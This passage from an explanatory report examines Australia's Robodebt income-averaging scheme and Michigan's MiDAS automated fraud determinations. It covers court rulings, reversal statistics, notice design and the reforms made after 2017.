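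Michigan's system averaged pay over a quarter, so it could not misdate pay by as much as Robodebt, which averaged over a year, but the consequence in Michigan was more serious. Robodebt used the invented income to raise a debt, while Michigan's system also used it to support a finding of fraud.

Michigan later re-examined these findings. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported on the 14,454 cases reviewed by then in which staff had originally had some involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them. In 72 per cent of the reversals, or roughly 4,950 cases, it had averaged wages over a whole quarter. Staff had therefore let averaged figures through in about a third of the cases reviewed.

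The 72 per cent figure shows how often the agency had found fraud without knowing what the person earned in the weeks at issue. It is not the share of claimants who were innocent, because by then the U.S. Department of Labor had disallowed the practice and Michigan reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Some claimants may have had undeclared earnings that nobody could now prove.

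### How many recipients had steady earnings

Direct evidence shows that the assumption behind averaging rarely held in Australia. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, examined it for the Royal Commission in *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), using government data on people who received any of five payments between 2010–11 and 2018–19. About 91 per cent of the people the agency reviewed between 2016 and 2019 had received one of these payments.

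Whiteford summarised the results in an article for Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with income, the share whose income was stable over a financial year was:

- less than 3 per cent for youth payments;
- around 5 per cent for Newstart and Austudy, a payment for older students;
- between 5 and 10 per cent for Parenting Payments.

More than 90 per cent of the people with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed by over A$200. When a payment falls by 60 cents for each extra dollar of income, an error of A$200 in assumed income changes the payment by A$120.

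Like the honest person in the worked example, many people received benefits for only part of a year. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point that year. Only 20 to 40 per cent of Newstart and Youth Allowance recipients had earnings while on the payment. The rest earned any wages in their tax records before or after they were on it.

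These figures show that averaging misdescribed the earnings of nearly everyone who had any. They do not measure how many debts were wrong, because someone with irregular pay may also have under-reported it, and some variations are too small to affect a payment. The agency could have known about the problem beforehand, since official statistics for 2014 showed that around 53 per cent of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. Whiteford notes that the proportion had been broadly stable since 2008.

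By Whiteford's count, Australia had also amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. One measure, the Income Bank, let students save the unused part of their income allowance from quiet fortnights and use it in busy ones. An annual average removes the difference between quiet and busy fortnights, so it cannot show how much allowance a student had saved.

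### Averaging before 2015

When criticism grew in early 2017, ministers replied that the system had not changed. Australian agencies had indeed matched income data and averaged earnings for more than 30 years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, partly supported this defence in April 2017. The office was satisfied that the data matching itself was unchanged. About 20 per cent of cases ended without a debt after contact with the recipient, much as they had under the manual process. The Ombudsman objected to critics calling this an error rate.

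The Ombudsman was right that a case closed without a debt is not an error, because an inquiry is meant to find out whether a debt exists. But the 20 per cent figure does not show whether the other debts were the right size, or whether people who never replied owed anything. The agency had kept the same matching process but changed what it did with the results.

Before Robodebt, averaging came at the end of an investigation. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, officers used it when they had contacted employers and recipients but still could not tell how much of a year's income belonged to the benefit period. An internal paper from June 2014 called it suitable only as a "last resort". The Royal Commission, quoted in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, found that officers had used it "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient".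 Officers also had other information that gave them some assurance about the result.

The old practice apparently produced few overestimates and few complaints. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy, but accuracy is plausible here because a recipient who agrees that their pay was steady has confirmed the one assumption averaging depends on.

Robodebt moved averaging to the start of the review process. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* records that, by the agency's own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged earnings, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system by late January 2017. The planners had seen the scheme as a change from usual practice. In November 2014 a senior official described the proposal as a "new method of review" that would calculate debts automatically "without verification from employers". The official's reason was that the agency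 had about 260,000 matches for one financial year but only enough staff for some 30,000 reviews.

The agency was short of staff, and leaving the other cases alone would have meant giving up some genuine debts. But it also had signs that averaging would distort the amounts. A planning document from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent. An overall figure can conceal much larger errors in individual cases, including debts for people who owed nothing. In another test, on cases from 2010–11, averaging produced an overpayment 94 per cent of the time. This may have been taken for a high success rate, even though it would have included people like the honest person in the worked example.

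Some older practices were also unsound, so a method's age is a poor argument for its accuracy or legality. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) describes a related method, in which the agency allocated employment income across more than one benefit period. For example, an officer might split a payslip that covered days in two reporting fortnights. Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment* says that this "is not Robodebt", and the two differ in scale. Splitting one payslip can put a few days' pay in the wrong fortnight, while averaging a tax total can put it in the wrong half of the year. Even so, the government has promised compensation for apportionment too. A press release on the website of Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, refers to "clear evidence it was invalid".

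The other half of the defence was that recipients could correct the figures. This would have worked for people who understood what was in dispute and still had the records. But the agency asked about pay from up to five years earlier, and at the start of the scheme the advice on its website was to keep payslips for only six months. Recipients now had to find the missing figures, a job officers had once done, to stop the agency from using the average to calculate a debt.

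### Who knew what people earned in each period

The person's pay for each fortnight in Australia, or each week in Michigan, would have exposed the error. Employers had these figures in their payroll records, and workers might have them on payslips or bank statements, but the tax office usually did not have them. In the worked example, the employer could have cleared the person just by giving the date the job ended.

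The Australian agency could have asked employers for income information. In November 2014 a policy adviser in the Department of Social Services pointed out that the agency had legal authority to obtain it.

The agency also had the recipients' own fortnightly reports from when they were claiming. These were not proof on their own, since a dishonest claimant would also have reported zero. But unlike the tax total, they covered the right periods, and a conflict between the two was a reason to telephone the employer.

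Employers do not always reply. Some employers in the Australian cases had gone out of business, and Michigan's agency complained that weekly breakdowns were often difficult to get. In its 2017 review, Michigan reversed a fraud finding if the employer did not supply the weekly figures. Under Robodebt, by contrast, when nobody supplied the fortnightly figures, the software used the average and raised the debt.

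## Michigan: fraud findings made without a caseworker

An averaged wage cannot show that a person intended to deceive, and the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) held no information about what claimants knew or intended. Michigan's agency tried to determine intent from answers to a multiple-choice form. If a claimant did not return the form, the software made a finding of fraud.

Most of the detail about this process comes from a lawsuit that five claimants brought against the agency's managers and contractors. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, ruled on it twice. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) set out the claimants' allegations, including that no employee looked at a fraud case unless the claimant appealed. The judges had to accept these allegations at that stage. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023) came after both sides had produced documents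 and questioned witnesses. By then it was clear that employees had opened files in the claimants' cases, and that software had taken over most of the cases afterwards.

### How the agency chose automatic decisions

According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 trial court ruling from the Eastern District of Michigan in the same lawsuit, a consulting firm called CSG had advised the agency to have the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the recommendation. This would have made it easier to accept the recommendation than to reject it, but a person would still have reviewed each case.

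*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 ruling from the Eastern District of Michigan, quotes the state's request for bids for MiDAS, which required a system that could decide "all issue types without staff intervention". The system also had to issue decisions on the existing information when someone had not answered a questionnaire. The system that MiDAS replaced had given claimants specific facts and left the decision to staff.

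CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they considered it too punitive. Their reluctance is understandable, since the penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment. A former director of the agency testified that no other state charged as much, and most states added 10 to 15 per cent. Staff who hesitated to impose such a penalty provided an informal check, which automatic decisions removed.

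### The case of Khadija Cole

Khadija Cole received unemployment benefits from March to June 2014 and had agreed to correspond with the agency electronically. The agency later noticed a discrepancy between her benefits and her earnings for the weeks from 5 April to 28 June. An employee opened a fraud case, and on 12 February 2015, more than seven months after her benefits ended, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account.

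According to the federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency also e-mailed Cole to tell her to check the account, but she testified that she never received any e-mail. The messages were generic and did not mention fraud or the consequences of ignoring them. Claimants who corresponded electronically had ten days to answer, and Cole did not answer within that time.

On 26 February, MiDAS found that Cole had committed fraud. The system's log of each case listed a user name beside every step an employee took and the word "batch" beside every step the software took. Cole's file went from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, and the log marked the change "batch".

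The agency's decision put her wages at exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks. Real pay can be that regular, but MiDAS would also have produced identical figures if it had divided a quarterly total of about $9,535 by 13, as Cole argued it had. The agency calculated that it had overpaid her by $362 a week, or $4,706 in all, and added a penalty of $18,824. It had already found fraud in October 2014 over one week's vacation pay, again after she failed to answer a questionnaire.

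Cole had 30 days to appeal. She testified that she learned of the fraud finding from a statement of debt that arrived by mail in the summer of 2016, more than a year after the deadline.

None of this proves that Cole was innocent. She filed for bankruptcy that October, and the following March she admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency. Such an admission is fairly weak evidence, because people may sign one to end a dispute they cannot afford. But even if she did hide her wages, MiDAS had not established this in February 2015, when it had only a discrepancy, apparently the result of averaging, and an unanswered form.

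If a claimant did not pay, MiDAS arranged to intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages. Interest ran at 1 per cent a month. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the state fund for penalties and interest from fraud cases grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

### Why silence counted as intent

The questionnaire had two questions. The agency first asked, "Did you intentionally provide false information to obtain benefits" to which the claimant was not entitled? An answer of "no" made no difference to the result. It then asked why the claimant believed they were entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers. Judge Alice Batchelder, who dissented from part of the Sixth Circuit's 2023 ruling, described what followed from each:

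| Claimant's response | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money" | Fraud |
| Someone else reported for me, or filed my claim | Fraud |
| I had not yet received the pay when I reported | Repayment, no fraud |
| I reported my pay after deductions | Repayment, no fraud |
| I misunderstood how to report, or thought my employer did it | Repayment, no fraud |
| "Other" | Case left the automatic process |
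| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

None of the answers on the form let claimants say that they had met the conditions for benefits. The MiDAS project manager testified that the agency presumed an overpayment, and probably fraud, before it sent the form. The answers therefore make sense only as excuses for a false report. A claimant who had reported correctly would have had to skip seven of them and choose "Other".

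An honest person could easily choose an answer that led to a fraud finding. Almost anyone who has lost a job could truthfully say they needed the money. A man whose daughter had filled in his claim online might tick the box saying someone else had filed it, and so might a victim of identity theft. The form had a space for a statement, but MiDAS ignored what claimants wrote there unless they had chosen "Other".

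The agency had designed the answers so that software could process them. In 2013 a computer could sort ticked boxes into fraud and mistake, but it could not have judged whether a written explanation was believable. The agency therefore decided in advance what each box meant, and what a missing reply meant, in rules it called "logic trees".

This last rule mattered most. Batchelder cites a U.S. Department of Labor finding that most of the automatic fraud decisions resulted from a failure to reply. MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims, so it often wrote to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to expect a letter. It used whatever address was on file, and the agency did not follow up on the thousands of letters returned as undeliverable.

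Michelle Davison, another of the five claimants, testified that she had probably moved by the time the agency sent her the questionnaire. The post office returned the fraud decision that followed. In December 2014 she called the agency and updated her address. The agency did not send the questionnaire again, but two weeks later it sent another fraud decision to the new address.

Some claimants were partly to blame. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the case is named, admitted that she had deleted e-mails from the agency and left its letters unread in her account. She had agreed to check the account, and an agency cannot let people stop an investigation by ignoring it. But a claimant's failure to read her mail in 2014 is not evidence that she lied in 2013. The form also did not warn claimants that the agency would treat silence as fraud, so the agency could not assume that those who did not reply had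 chosen to accept the accusation.

Even a prompt reply did not always prevent a fraud finding. In September 2012, before MiDAS existed, Hyon Pak answered three questionnaires within two days. He ignored two more that arrived in October because he thought they were duplicates. In December 2014 an employee typed his handwritten answers into MiDAS, and about four hours later the software closed his cases with four fraud findings. The agency reversed the findings after letting him appeal late.

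### What the notices left out

CSG had recommended a clearer questionnaire, with a title that mentioned fraud, a statement in bold type that the employer had supplied evidence of an overpayment, and the amount the claimant might have to pay. The agency adopted none of these changes. Its title referred only to "possible ineligibility or disqualification", which would not have worried someone who had stopped claiming benefits two years earlier.

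After a fraud finding, MiDAS issued three documents. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant, for example because they had left a job voluntarily. Another stated that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. The third listed the money owed. Batchelder noted that they came in separate envelopes and did not refer to one another, and that the first two had the same title. None explained why the agency believed the claimant had acted on purpose. They mentioned the 30-day deadline for an appeal, but not that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

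In April 2016 the state's Auditor General criticised both the notices and the investigations behind them. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the auditor wanted the agency to gather more information before accusing people of fraud, and to explain its accusations better. Claimants who did not know why they were accused could not supply the missing information. The auditor also found that the agency had left more than 90 per cent of calls to its helpline unanswered, so claimants were unlikely to find out by phone.

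### Four reversal rates

According to Michigan Public, the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public reported in a December 2016 headline that 93 per cent of the state's fraud findings were wrong, but the state had re-examined only some of them. Batchelder puts the number re-examined at 22,427, all of them automatic decisions, and adds that the 93 per cent figure was later questioned.

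The state then turned to cases in which staff had played some part, and announced interim results for these in May 2017. The final totals appeared that August in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Announced | Cases re-examined | How the agency first decided them | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
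| December 2016 | 22,427 | By software | 93% |
| May 2017 | 14,454 | With some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | 40,195 | By software | 85% |
| August 2017 | 22,589 | After referral to an investigator | 44% |

The August figures are final totals, so they should not be added to the earlier ones. They cover 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, of which the agency reversed about 44,100, or 70 per cent. Another 4,955 cases had gone through appeals. The total of 67,739 is well above the 53,633 in the earlier report, but only one below the 67,740 that the state gave the trial court.

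The reversal rate for automatic decisions fell from 93 to 85 per cent as the state examined more of them. If the 40,195 cases include the original 22,427, then the state reversed only about 75 per cent of the rest. The first cases were not typical of the others, so applying their reversal rate to every fraud finding exaggerated the total.

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a different figure, a "92% error rate", which it attributes to a state audit. The figure comes from appeals, only 8 per cent of which ended with a finding of fraud upheld. It is therefore the reversal rate among people who appealed, and people with a good defence are more likely to appeal.

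### What staff involvement changed

According to the agency, software alone decided 40,195 cases, using the information available. It also started the other 22,589 cases but referred them to an investigator "for further review or action". The agency later reversed 85 per cent of the automatic decisions and 44 per cent of those that had gone to an investigator.

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so it does not follow that investigators prevented half of the errors. Claimants who chose "Other" on the form left the automatic process, while those who never replied stayed in it. Investigators therefore probably saw more people who had offered an explanation and fewer who had never received their letters.

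This difference alone could produce the gap. As an invented example, suppose the agency later reversed 90 per cent of findings against people who had not replied and 40 per cent of findings against people who had, no matter who made the original decision. If 90 per cent of the people in the automatic cases and 8 per cent of those in the investigators' cases had not replied, the reversal rates would be 85 and 44 per cent, even though the investigators had not improved any decisions.

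A reversal also does not prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had "received benefits to which they were not entitled" but had not intended fraud. This is plausible for the automatic decisions, which account for more than three quarters of the reversals. It is less plausible for the cases involving staff, because most of the reversals there involved averaged wages, which do not establish an overpayment either.

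The findings that the agency upheld are also uncertain, because it was reviewing its own decisions and could not always reach the people concerned. In October 2016 it mailed a new decision to Kristen Mendyk, one of the five claimants, but the letter came back as undeliverable, as several earlier ones had.

About 9,900 of the 22,589 fraud findings that involved investigators were later reversed. One likely reason is that the staff had often learned nothing new. The Eastern District of Michigan found that employees could make fraud decisions by applying the same logic trees as the software. In Davison's case, the relevant part of the log lists an employee's name beside every step but one. The employees still found fraud because she had not answered a questionnaire. She won her appeal in May 2017.

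The reasons for the reversals up to May 2017 suggest what a proper check could have found. In 15 per cent of them, or about 1,030 cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 per cent, or about 515 cases, information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. In 5 per cent there had been no overpayment, so there could be no fraud. An investigator who had telephoned the claimant, or waited longer for the post, might have avoided many of these findings.

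### The changes after August 2015

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. But when the U.S. Department of Labor told her in September that software could not decide fraud cases, she replied that no federal rule prohibited it.

The agency kept using MiDAS, but said in December 2016 that trained staff now investigated and decided every fraud case, and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The Associated Press (2017) reports that Michigan's governor signed a law in January 2017 requiring human involvement in fraud findings.

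The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* alleged that the staff who took over after August 2015 used no more discretion than the software had. The Eastern District of Michigan's 2018 ruling set out this allegation but did not decide whether it was true. Davison's case, however, shows that an employee's involvement could add little.

### The pandemic

In 2020, by contrast, claims rose so fast that the agency did not have enough staff to examine them. The Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity (2020) explained that the agency had moved key investigators to help get payments out, and had hired contractors to answer telephones, collect facts and settle simple questions. The department accepted that both decisions had probably left the agency more exposed to fraud, but pointed out that other states had done much the same.

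McClallen, reporting on a later state audit for *The Michigan Star*, writes that the agency also removed many of its fraud checks to speed up payments. The auditors found billions of dollars in fraudulent overpayments across several programmes. In Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary federal programme for people who did not qualify for ordinary unemployment benefits, the agency had identified only 28 claims, worth $342,000 in total, as intentional misrepresentation.

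Bridge Michigan reports the same audit's estimate that $10.2 billion went to people who were "ineligible or potentially ineligible". That category is much wider than fraud, and the agency was partly at fault because, for claims worth $8.3 billion, its forms had not required people to certify each week that they met one of the federal conditions for pandemic assistance.

Software also contributed to the difficulty. In its reply to another audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that MiDAS could open a case and send a questionnaire when ordinary information conflicted, but that nobody had programmed it to do this for questions that arose only in the pandemic programmes. More than eight years after automatic fraud decisions ended, staff still relied on MiDAS to route cases to them.

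Michigan News Source quotes the auditors' finding that agency staff sometimes closed cases from computer matches "without conducting required investigation or fact finding", and did not always pursue employers and claimants who failed to answer. Under the old rules, the agency treated a claimant who did not reply as having committed fraud. Now it might drop the case instead, which was far less harmful to honest people but still did not establish the facts.

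The auditors also found that MiDAS calculated penalties wrongly. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency had set them too low in at least 49.4 per cent of cases, partly because of faulty programming, and may have missed the chance to charge another $840 million. In 2014 the system had been charging people four times what they supposedly owed.

By the end of 2023 the agency was calling MiDAS antiquated and had ordered a $78 million replacement. The new system was not yet in place in April 2024, when an official from the Auditor General's office appeared before state lawmakers. WEMU (2024) reports that the office expected to resume audits "in a couple of years", once the agency had had time to introduce the new software.

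## Australia: notices that left recipients to disprove the debt

Under Robodebt, as under Michigan's system, a person could lose a case by not replying, although the result was a debt and not a finding of fraud. Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme, wrote to people who had declared less income than their employers had reported. If they gave no reply or an incomplete one, the department averaged the employer's figure and sent them a bill. Before July 2015, the department had treated a missing reply as a reason to write to the employer.

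### Reviews before July 2015

Much of what is known about the older procedure comes from *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. It put the number of discrepancies at roughly 300,000 a year, of which compliance officers investigated the riskiest 20,000 or so.

If an officer suspected an overpayment, they sent the recipient a legal notice demanding payslips or other documents. Someone still on benefits who ignored the notice could lose their payments, and a former recipient could in theory go to prison for up to 12 months, but ignoring it did not create a debt. The officer then used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, and worked out any overpayment from the pay in each fortnight.

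The department's guidelines allowed averaging only at the end of an investigation. Even then, they reminded staff that a debt needed evidence and warned that a 12-month average would be wrong for someone who had worked for only part of the year, which is the error Robodebt later made.

### How the department removed the checks

The government adopted the scheme in its May 2015 budget as part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, most of the savings were to come from matching employment income. The department forecast gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the first 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 a review. It hoped to get this money mainly by recovering debts from recipients rather than by cutting its wage bill. It could review that many people only if each case took very little staff time, so it planned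 to stop writing to employers, let software send the letters and have recipients enter their own pay details online.

From July 2015, officers reviewed 100,000 cases by an interim procedure, without legal notices or requests to employers. The department sent each recipient an ordinary letter asking them to phone within 21 days and warning that it would otherwise rely on tax data. If the recipient did not phone, or could not supply all the information, the officer averaged the tax figure by hand. Staff had therefore stopped verifying incomes a year before software took over the work.

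In July 2016 the department released about 1,000 cases into an online system, and from September it sent 20,000 letters a week. It expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, nearly 40 times the number that officers used to complete in a year. The new procedure had four steps:

1. Software sent a letter, with the employer's figures, to the person's online government account or last known address.
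2. The person had 21 days to log on and confirm or correct the figures.
3. If they had not logged on after 14 days, the software sent a reminder.
4. If they still did not respond, it averaged the employer's figure over the reported dates of the job, calculated any debt, added a 10 per cent penalty and sent a bill.

If someone entered their pay for only some fortnights, the software spread the rest of the total evenly across the remaining fortnights. It referred implausible answers to an officer, who could ask for payslips. If the person could not support their answer, the department used the tax figure instead.

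### What the letters left out

The first online letters asked people to "confirm" their income information. As Glenn pointed out, someone who saw the correct total for the year might think that confirming it would settle the matter, but the software then averaged the total. Neither the letter nor the website clearly explained this, or warned that accepting the tax figure could make a debt larger. People who confirmed a correct total could therefore end up with the same false debt as people who never replied.

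Until 20 January 2017, the letters also left out the number of the department's compliance helpline. The Royal Commission found that staff had deliberately omitted it to make recipients reply online, drawing on "behavioural insights", or research on how people respond to messages. Many recipients called Centrelink's general lines instead, where they waited longer and reached staff who knew little about the system. Many files had notes instructing staff to send callers back to their online accounts. The letters did not explain that people could ask for more time or for an officer's help.

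The penalty was hard to avoid for similar reasons. The law exempted anyone with a "reasonable excuse" for failing to provide income information, but the letters of July 2016 did not mention the exemption. In August the department added a mention of it to the first letter, but not to the reminder or the bill. Before telling people they had a debt, the website asked whether "personal factors" had affected their ability to declare their income correctly. Someone who believed they had declared it correctly would naturally answer no, and the software would then add the penalty to any debt.

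The department wrote to people that they "need to tell us" about their income, but its letters were not formal notices under social security law. The Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had considered what legal basis the department had for asking. Unlike the old notice, the new letter could not legally compel an answer, yet ignoring it could cost the recipient thousands of dollars.

The bill gave the amount of the debt and directed the recipient online for details. It did not explain the calculation, so a recipient could not tell which fortnights had wrong figures.

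### Letters that went unanswered

The system sent notices to many people who had stopped receiving Centrelink payments years before. Some had moved. Others had an account on myGov, the government's shared website, but no longer checked it for messages about benefits. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms G had set up her account only to use Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. She found out about her debt a few days before giving birth, and the department passed it to a collection agency while she was caring for a sick newborn. Another woman, Ms B, was overseas when her letters went to her parents' house, where she had not lived for years.

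The department had good reason to expect this. In mid-2015 it tested its approach on 2,600 people, and about 60 per cent did not respond. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings, notes that this was far more than the budget planners had assumed. About half of those who made contact accepted the tax data. At those rates, the department would decide roughly 80 per cent of cases on tax data alone. By late January 2017, about three quarters of the people who had gone through the online system had debts calculated by averaging.

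Staff drafted a briefing on the trial for the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell. According to a November 2015 email, Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the scheme, had advised that the briefing would not go to her. The Royal Commission could not establish whether she heard the results another way.

In the trial, the department also calculated a debt in 69.6 per cent of cases. It based most of the results on unverified tax data, so this figure does not measure how many people owed money.

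### Why people could not find their payslips

The reviews went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so by early 2017 some of the missing payslips were six or seven years old. The tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. Some former employers had lost their payroll records or had paid in cash. Others were relatives or former partners the recipient had cut off contact with, sometimes after violence.

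The department's policy was to accept bank statements when nothing better was available, but several people told the Ombudsman's office that staff had refused them. In *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Community Legal Centres Australia describes evidence that Centrelink would not review some debts unless the person had bank statements or payslips.

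Even people with good records could get stuck. Ms D had payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but could not work out where to enter her pay for each fortnight. She accepted the tax data, and the system averaged it. Her case is one of six in Glenn's report in which a later reassessment greatly reduced the debt:

| Recipient | What went wrong | First debt | After reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
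| Ms D | Could not see how to enter fortnightly pay | A$2,203 | A$332 |
| Mr S | Confirmed the correct yearly total | A$3,777 | A$0 |
| Ms H | Did not answer the first letter; employer had reported the wrong dates | A$5,875 | A$0 |
| Ms G | Letters went to an account she used only for Medicare | A$2,914 | A$610 |
| Ms B | Letters went to her parents' address | A$1,442 | A$268 |
| Ms C | Agreed with the totals and could not see how to correct the fortnights | A$4,386 | A$508 |

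The six debts fell from a total of about A$20,600 to about A$1,700. Glenn chose these cases from complaints, so they can't be used to estimate the average error. Four of the six people still owed something, which suggests that the discrepancies were worth asking about, but the first bill was far too high in every case.

### Who had to prove the debt

The government did not change the law on what counted as a debt, so the department still needed evidence that it had overpaid someone. In practice, though, the new procedure shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to disprove the income the department had assumed. If they could not, because a business had closed or a payslip was lost, the department treated them as owing the money.

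The department kept its power to demand records from employers but stopped using it for these reviews, to save staff time. A June 2014 internal paper suggested promoting the proposal as a way to relieve employers and other third parties of a regulatory burden. The change did save employers some paperwork, but it left recipients to obtain the records, and they had no legal power to make an employer reply.

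Ms H's case shows how much difference one enquiry could make. Her employer had told the tax office that she worked there for all of 2010–11, but she had left in November 2010 and then claimed benefits. In late 2016 she sent Centrelink her bank statements and employment contract. An officer mistakenly concluded that she had worked the whole year, and a collection agency demanded the money. She asked if Centrelink could contact the employer, which had changed hands several times, but staff told her that was her responsibility. A note on her file showed that Centrelink had already contacted the employer, which in December 2010 had confirmed the date she left.

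Staff as well as software failed here, since an officer had examined the case and missed the note. But finding such evidence was part of the officer's job under the older procedure, whereas under Robodebt staff usually looked for it only after the recipient had disputed the result.

### The department's case for the scheme

The department argued that it was only asking people to explain a difference between two records. Recipients had a legal duty to report their income, and they knew better than anyone what they had earned. The old procedure had left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined. Glenn agreed that it was "entirely reasonable" to ask people for an explanation.

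Officials also claimed that the online system asked for fewer documents than before. The software could accept a recipient's figures without proof if they seemed reasonable. Recipients could submit new figures at any time, even after receiving a bill, and there was no limit on reassessments. The department excluded people it classed as vulnerable from the fully automatic process. By the end of February 2017, it had received complaints about fewer than 1 per cent of its letters.

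These arguments justify sending a letter. A man Glenn calls Mr R reported his earnings over the phone and had no debt, and nobody had to contact his employer. The arguments are much weaker for people who never saw the letter or did not understand the request. A right to submit new figures did not help them before the bill arrived, and by then some were dealing with debt collectors.

The low complaint rate is poor evidence too, because the department did not count many disputes as complaints. Approaches to the Ombudsman's office about Centrelink rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. Protection for vulnerable people depended largely on flags that Centrelink had designed to show who might struggle with the rules for jobseekers. Ms C, who had no such flag, wrote to a minister that she had lost her job and had suicidal thoughts because of the stress of the dispute.

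The software could average a person's earnings after sending them two letters, without anyone having contacted their employer. Yet the department described averaging as a "last resort", which it used only when someone had not provided their actual earnings.

### The 2014 advice and the Cabinet proposal

The Department of Social Services, a separate department, was responsible for the law on benefits. When Human Services described its idea in October 2014, Social Services officials reacted badly. Their in-house lawyers advised that a debt calculated from a yearly average might not be "derived consistently with the legislative framework". Separate policy advice pointed out that the amount could be wrong. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director within Human Services, worried that the proposal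 was going forward without testing.

Human Services had a 2014 analysis, cited in the Attorney-General's Department summary, in which just over 95 per cent of debts calculated from averages differed from the amounts that officers had calculated manually. Some of the differences may have been small, but the department should have concluded that averaging could not replace the officers' work.

In January 2015, while the two departments were drafting a brief for ministers, Social Services again objected that the scheme needed new legislation. Withnell responded by removing the reference to legislation from the draft, along with the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning". Social Services managed to restore the warning about legislation, but not a clear explanation of why the scheme needed it. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, signed the brief on 20 February and told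 the departments to work on the changes required.

By 3 March, Human Services had turned the brief into a Cabinet proposal that stated no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. The version that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had really changed. The number of reviews was the same, and the forecast savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Leaving averaging out of the proposal avoided a debate over legislation. A law permitting averaging would have been difficult to pass because it would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, years after they had spent the money.

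The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while the proposal was being prepared. Those officers had raised the legal objection and were best placed to raise it again. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer him to prosecutors, because they could not have used key statements from its investigation at his trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

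It also found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had criticised him for allowing Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared.

Staff who worked on the reviews also warned of problems. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the interim procedure did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt. In early 2016 she told her supervisor, a staff help desk and more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns. On the day Taylor wrote, Campbell assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income.

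### The repairs of 2017 and after

By then the press was full of stories about false debts, and the department began to repair the system. It put the helpline number in the letters from 20 January, at first in bold on the front page and later in ordinary type on the back. In February it made larger changes:

- It sent the first letter and first reminder by registered post, and tried to telephone people who still did not reply.
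- It looked for newer addresses in other government records.
- It gave people 28 days from the day they received the letter, instead of 21 days from its date.
- It let them log on without a myGov account and enter figures from bank statements.
- It referred more cases to officers, including any in which the person disputed part of the assessment.
- It stopped adding the penalty automatically for people who replied and said that personal circumstances had affected their reporting.

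The department also promised to pause recovery during an internal review. From February to August 2017 it stopped applying averages to people who had received a letter but had not completed a review. When it resumed, a staff member had to take a manual step before the system could calculate a debt from averages.

These changes helped people who could supply their fortnightly pay. Under the version of the scheme that began in February 2017, about 48 per cent of those who received a first letter had no debt, compared with about 20 per cent in late 2016. Better contact with recipients probably explains part of the increase. The department had also reviewed many of the riskiest cases first, so later cases may have been less likely to involve an overpayment, and some people may never have finished their review.

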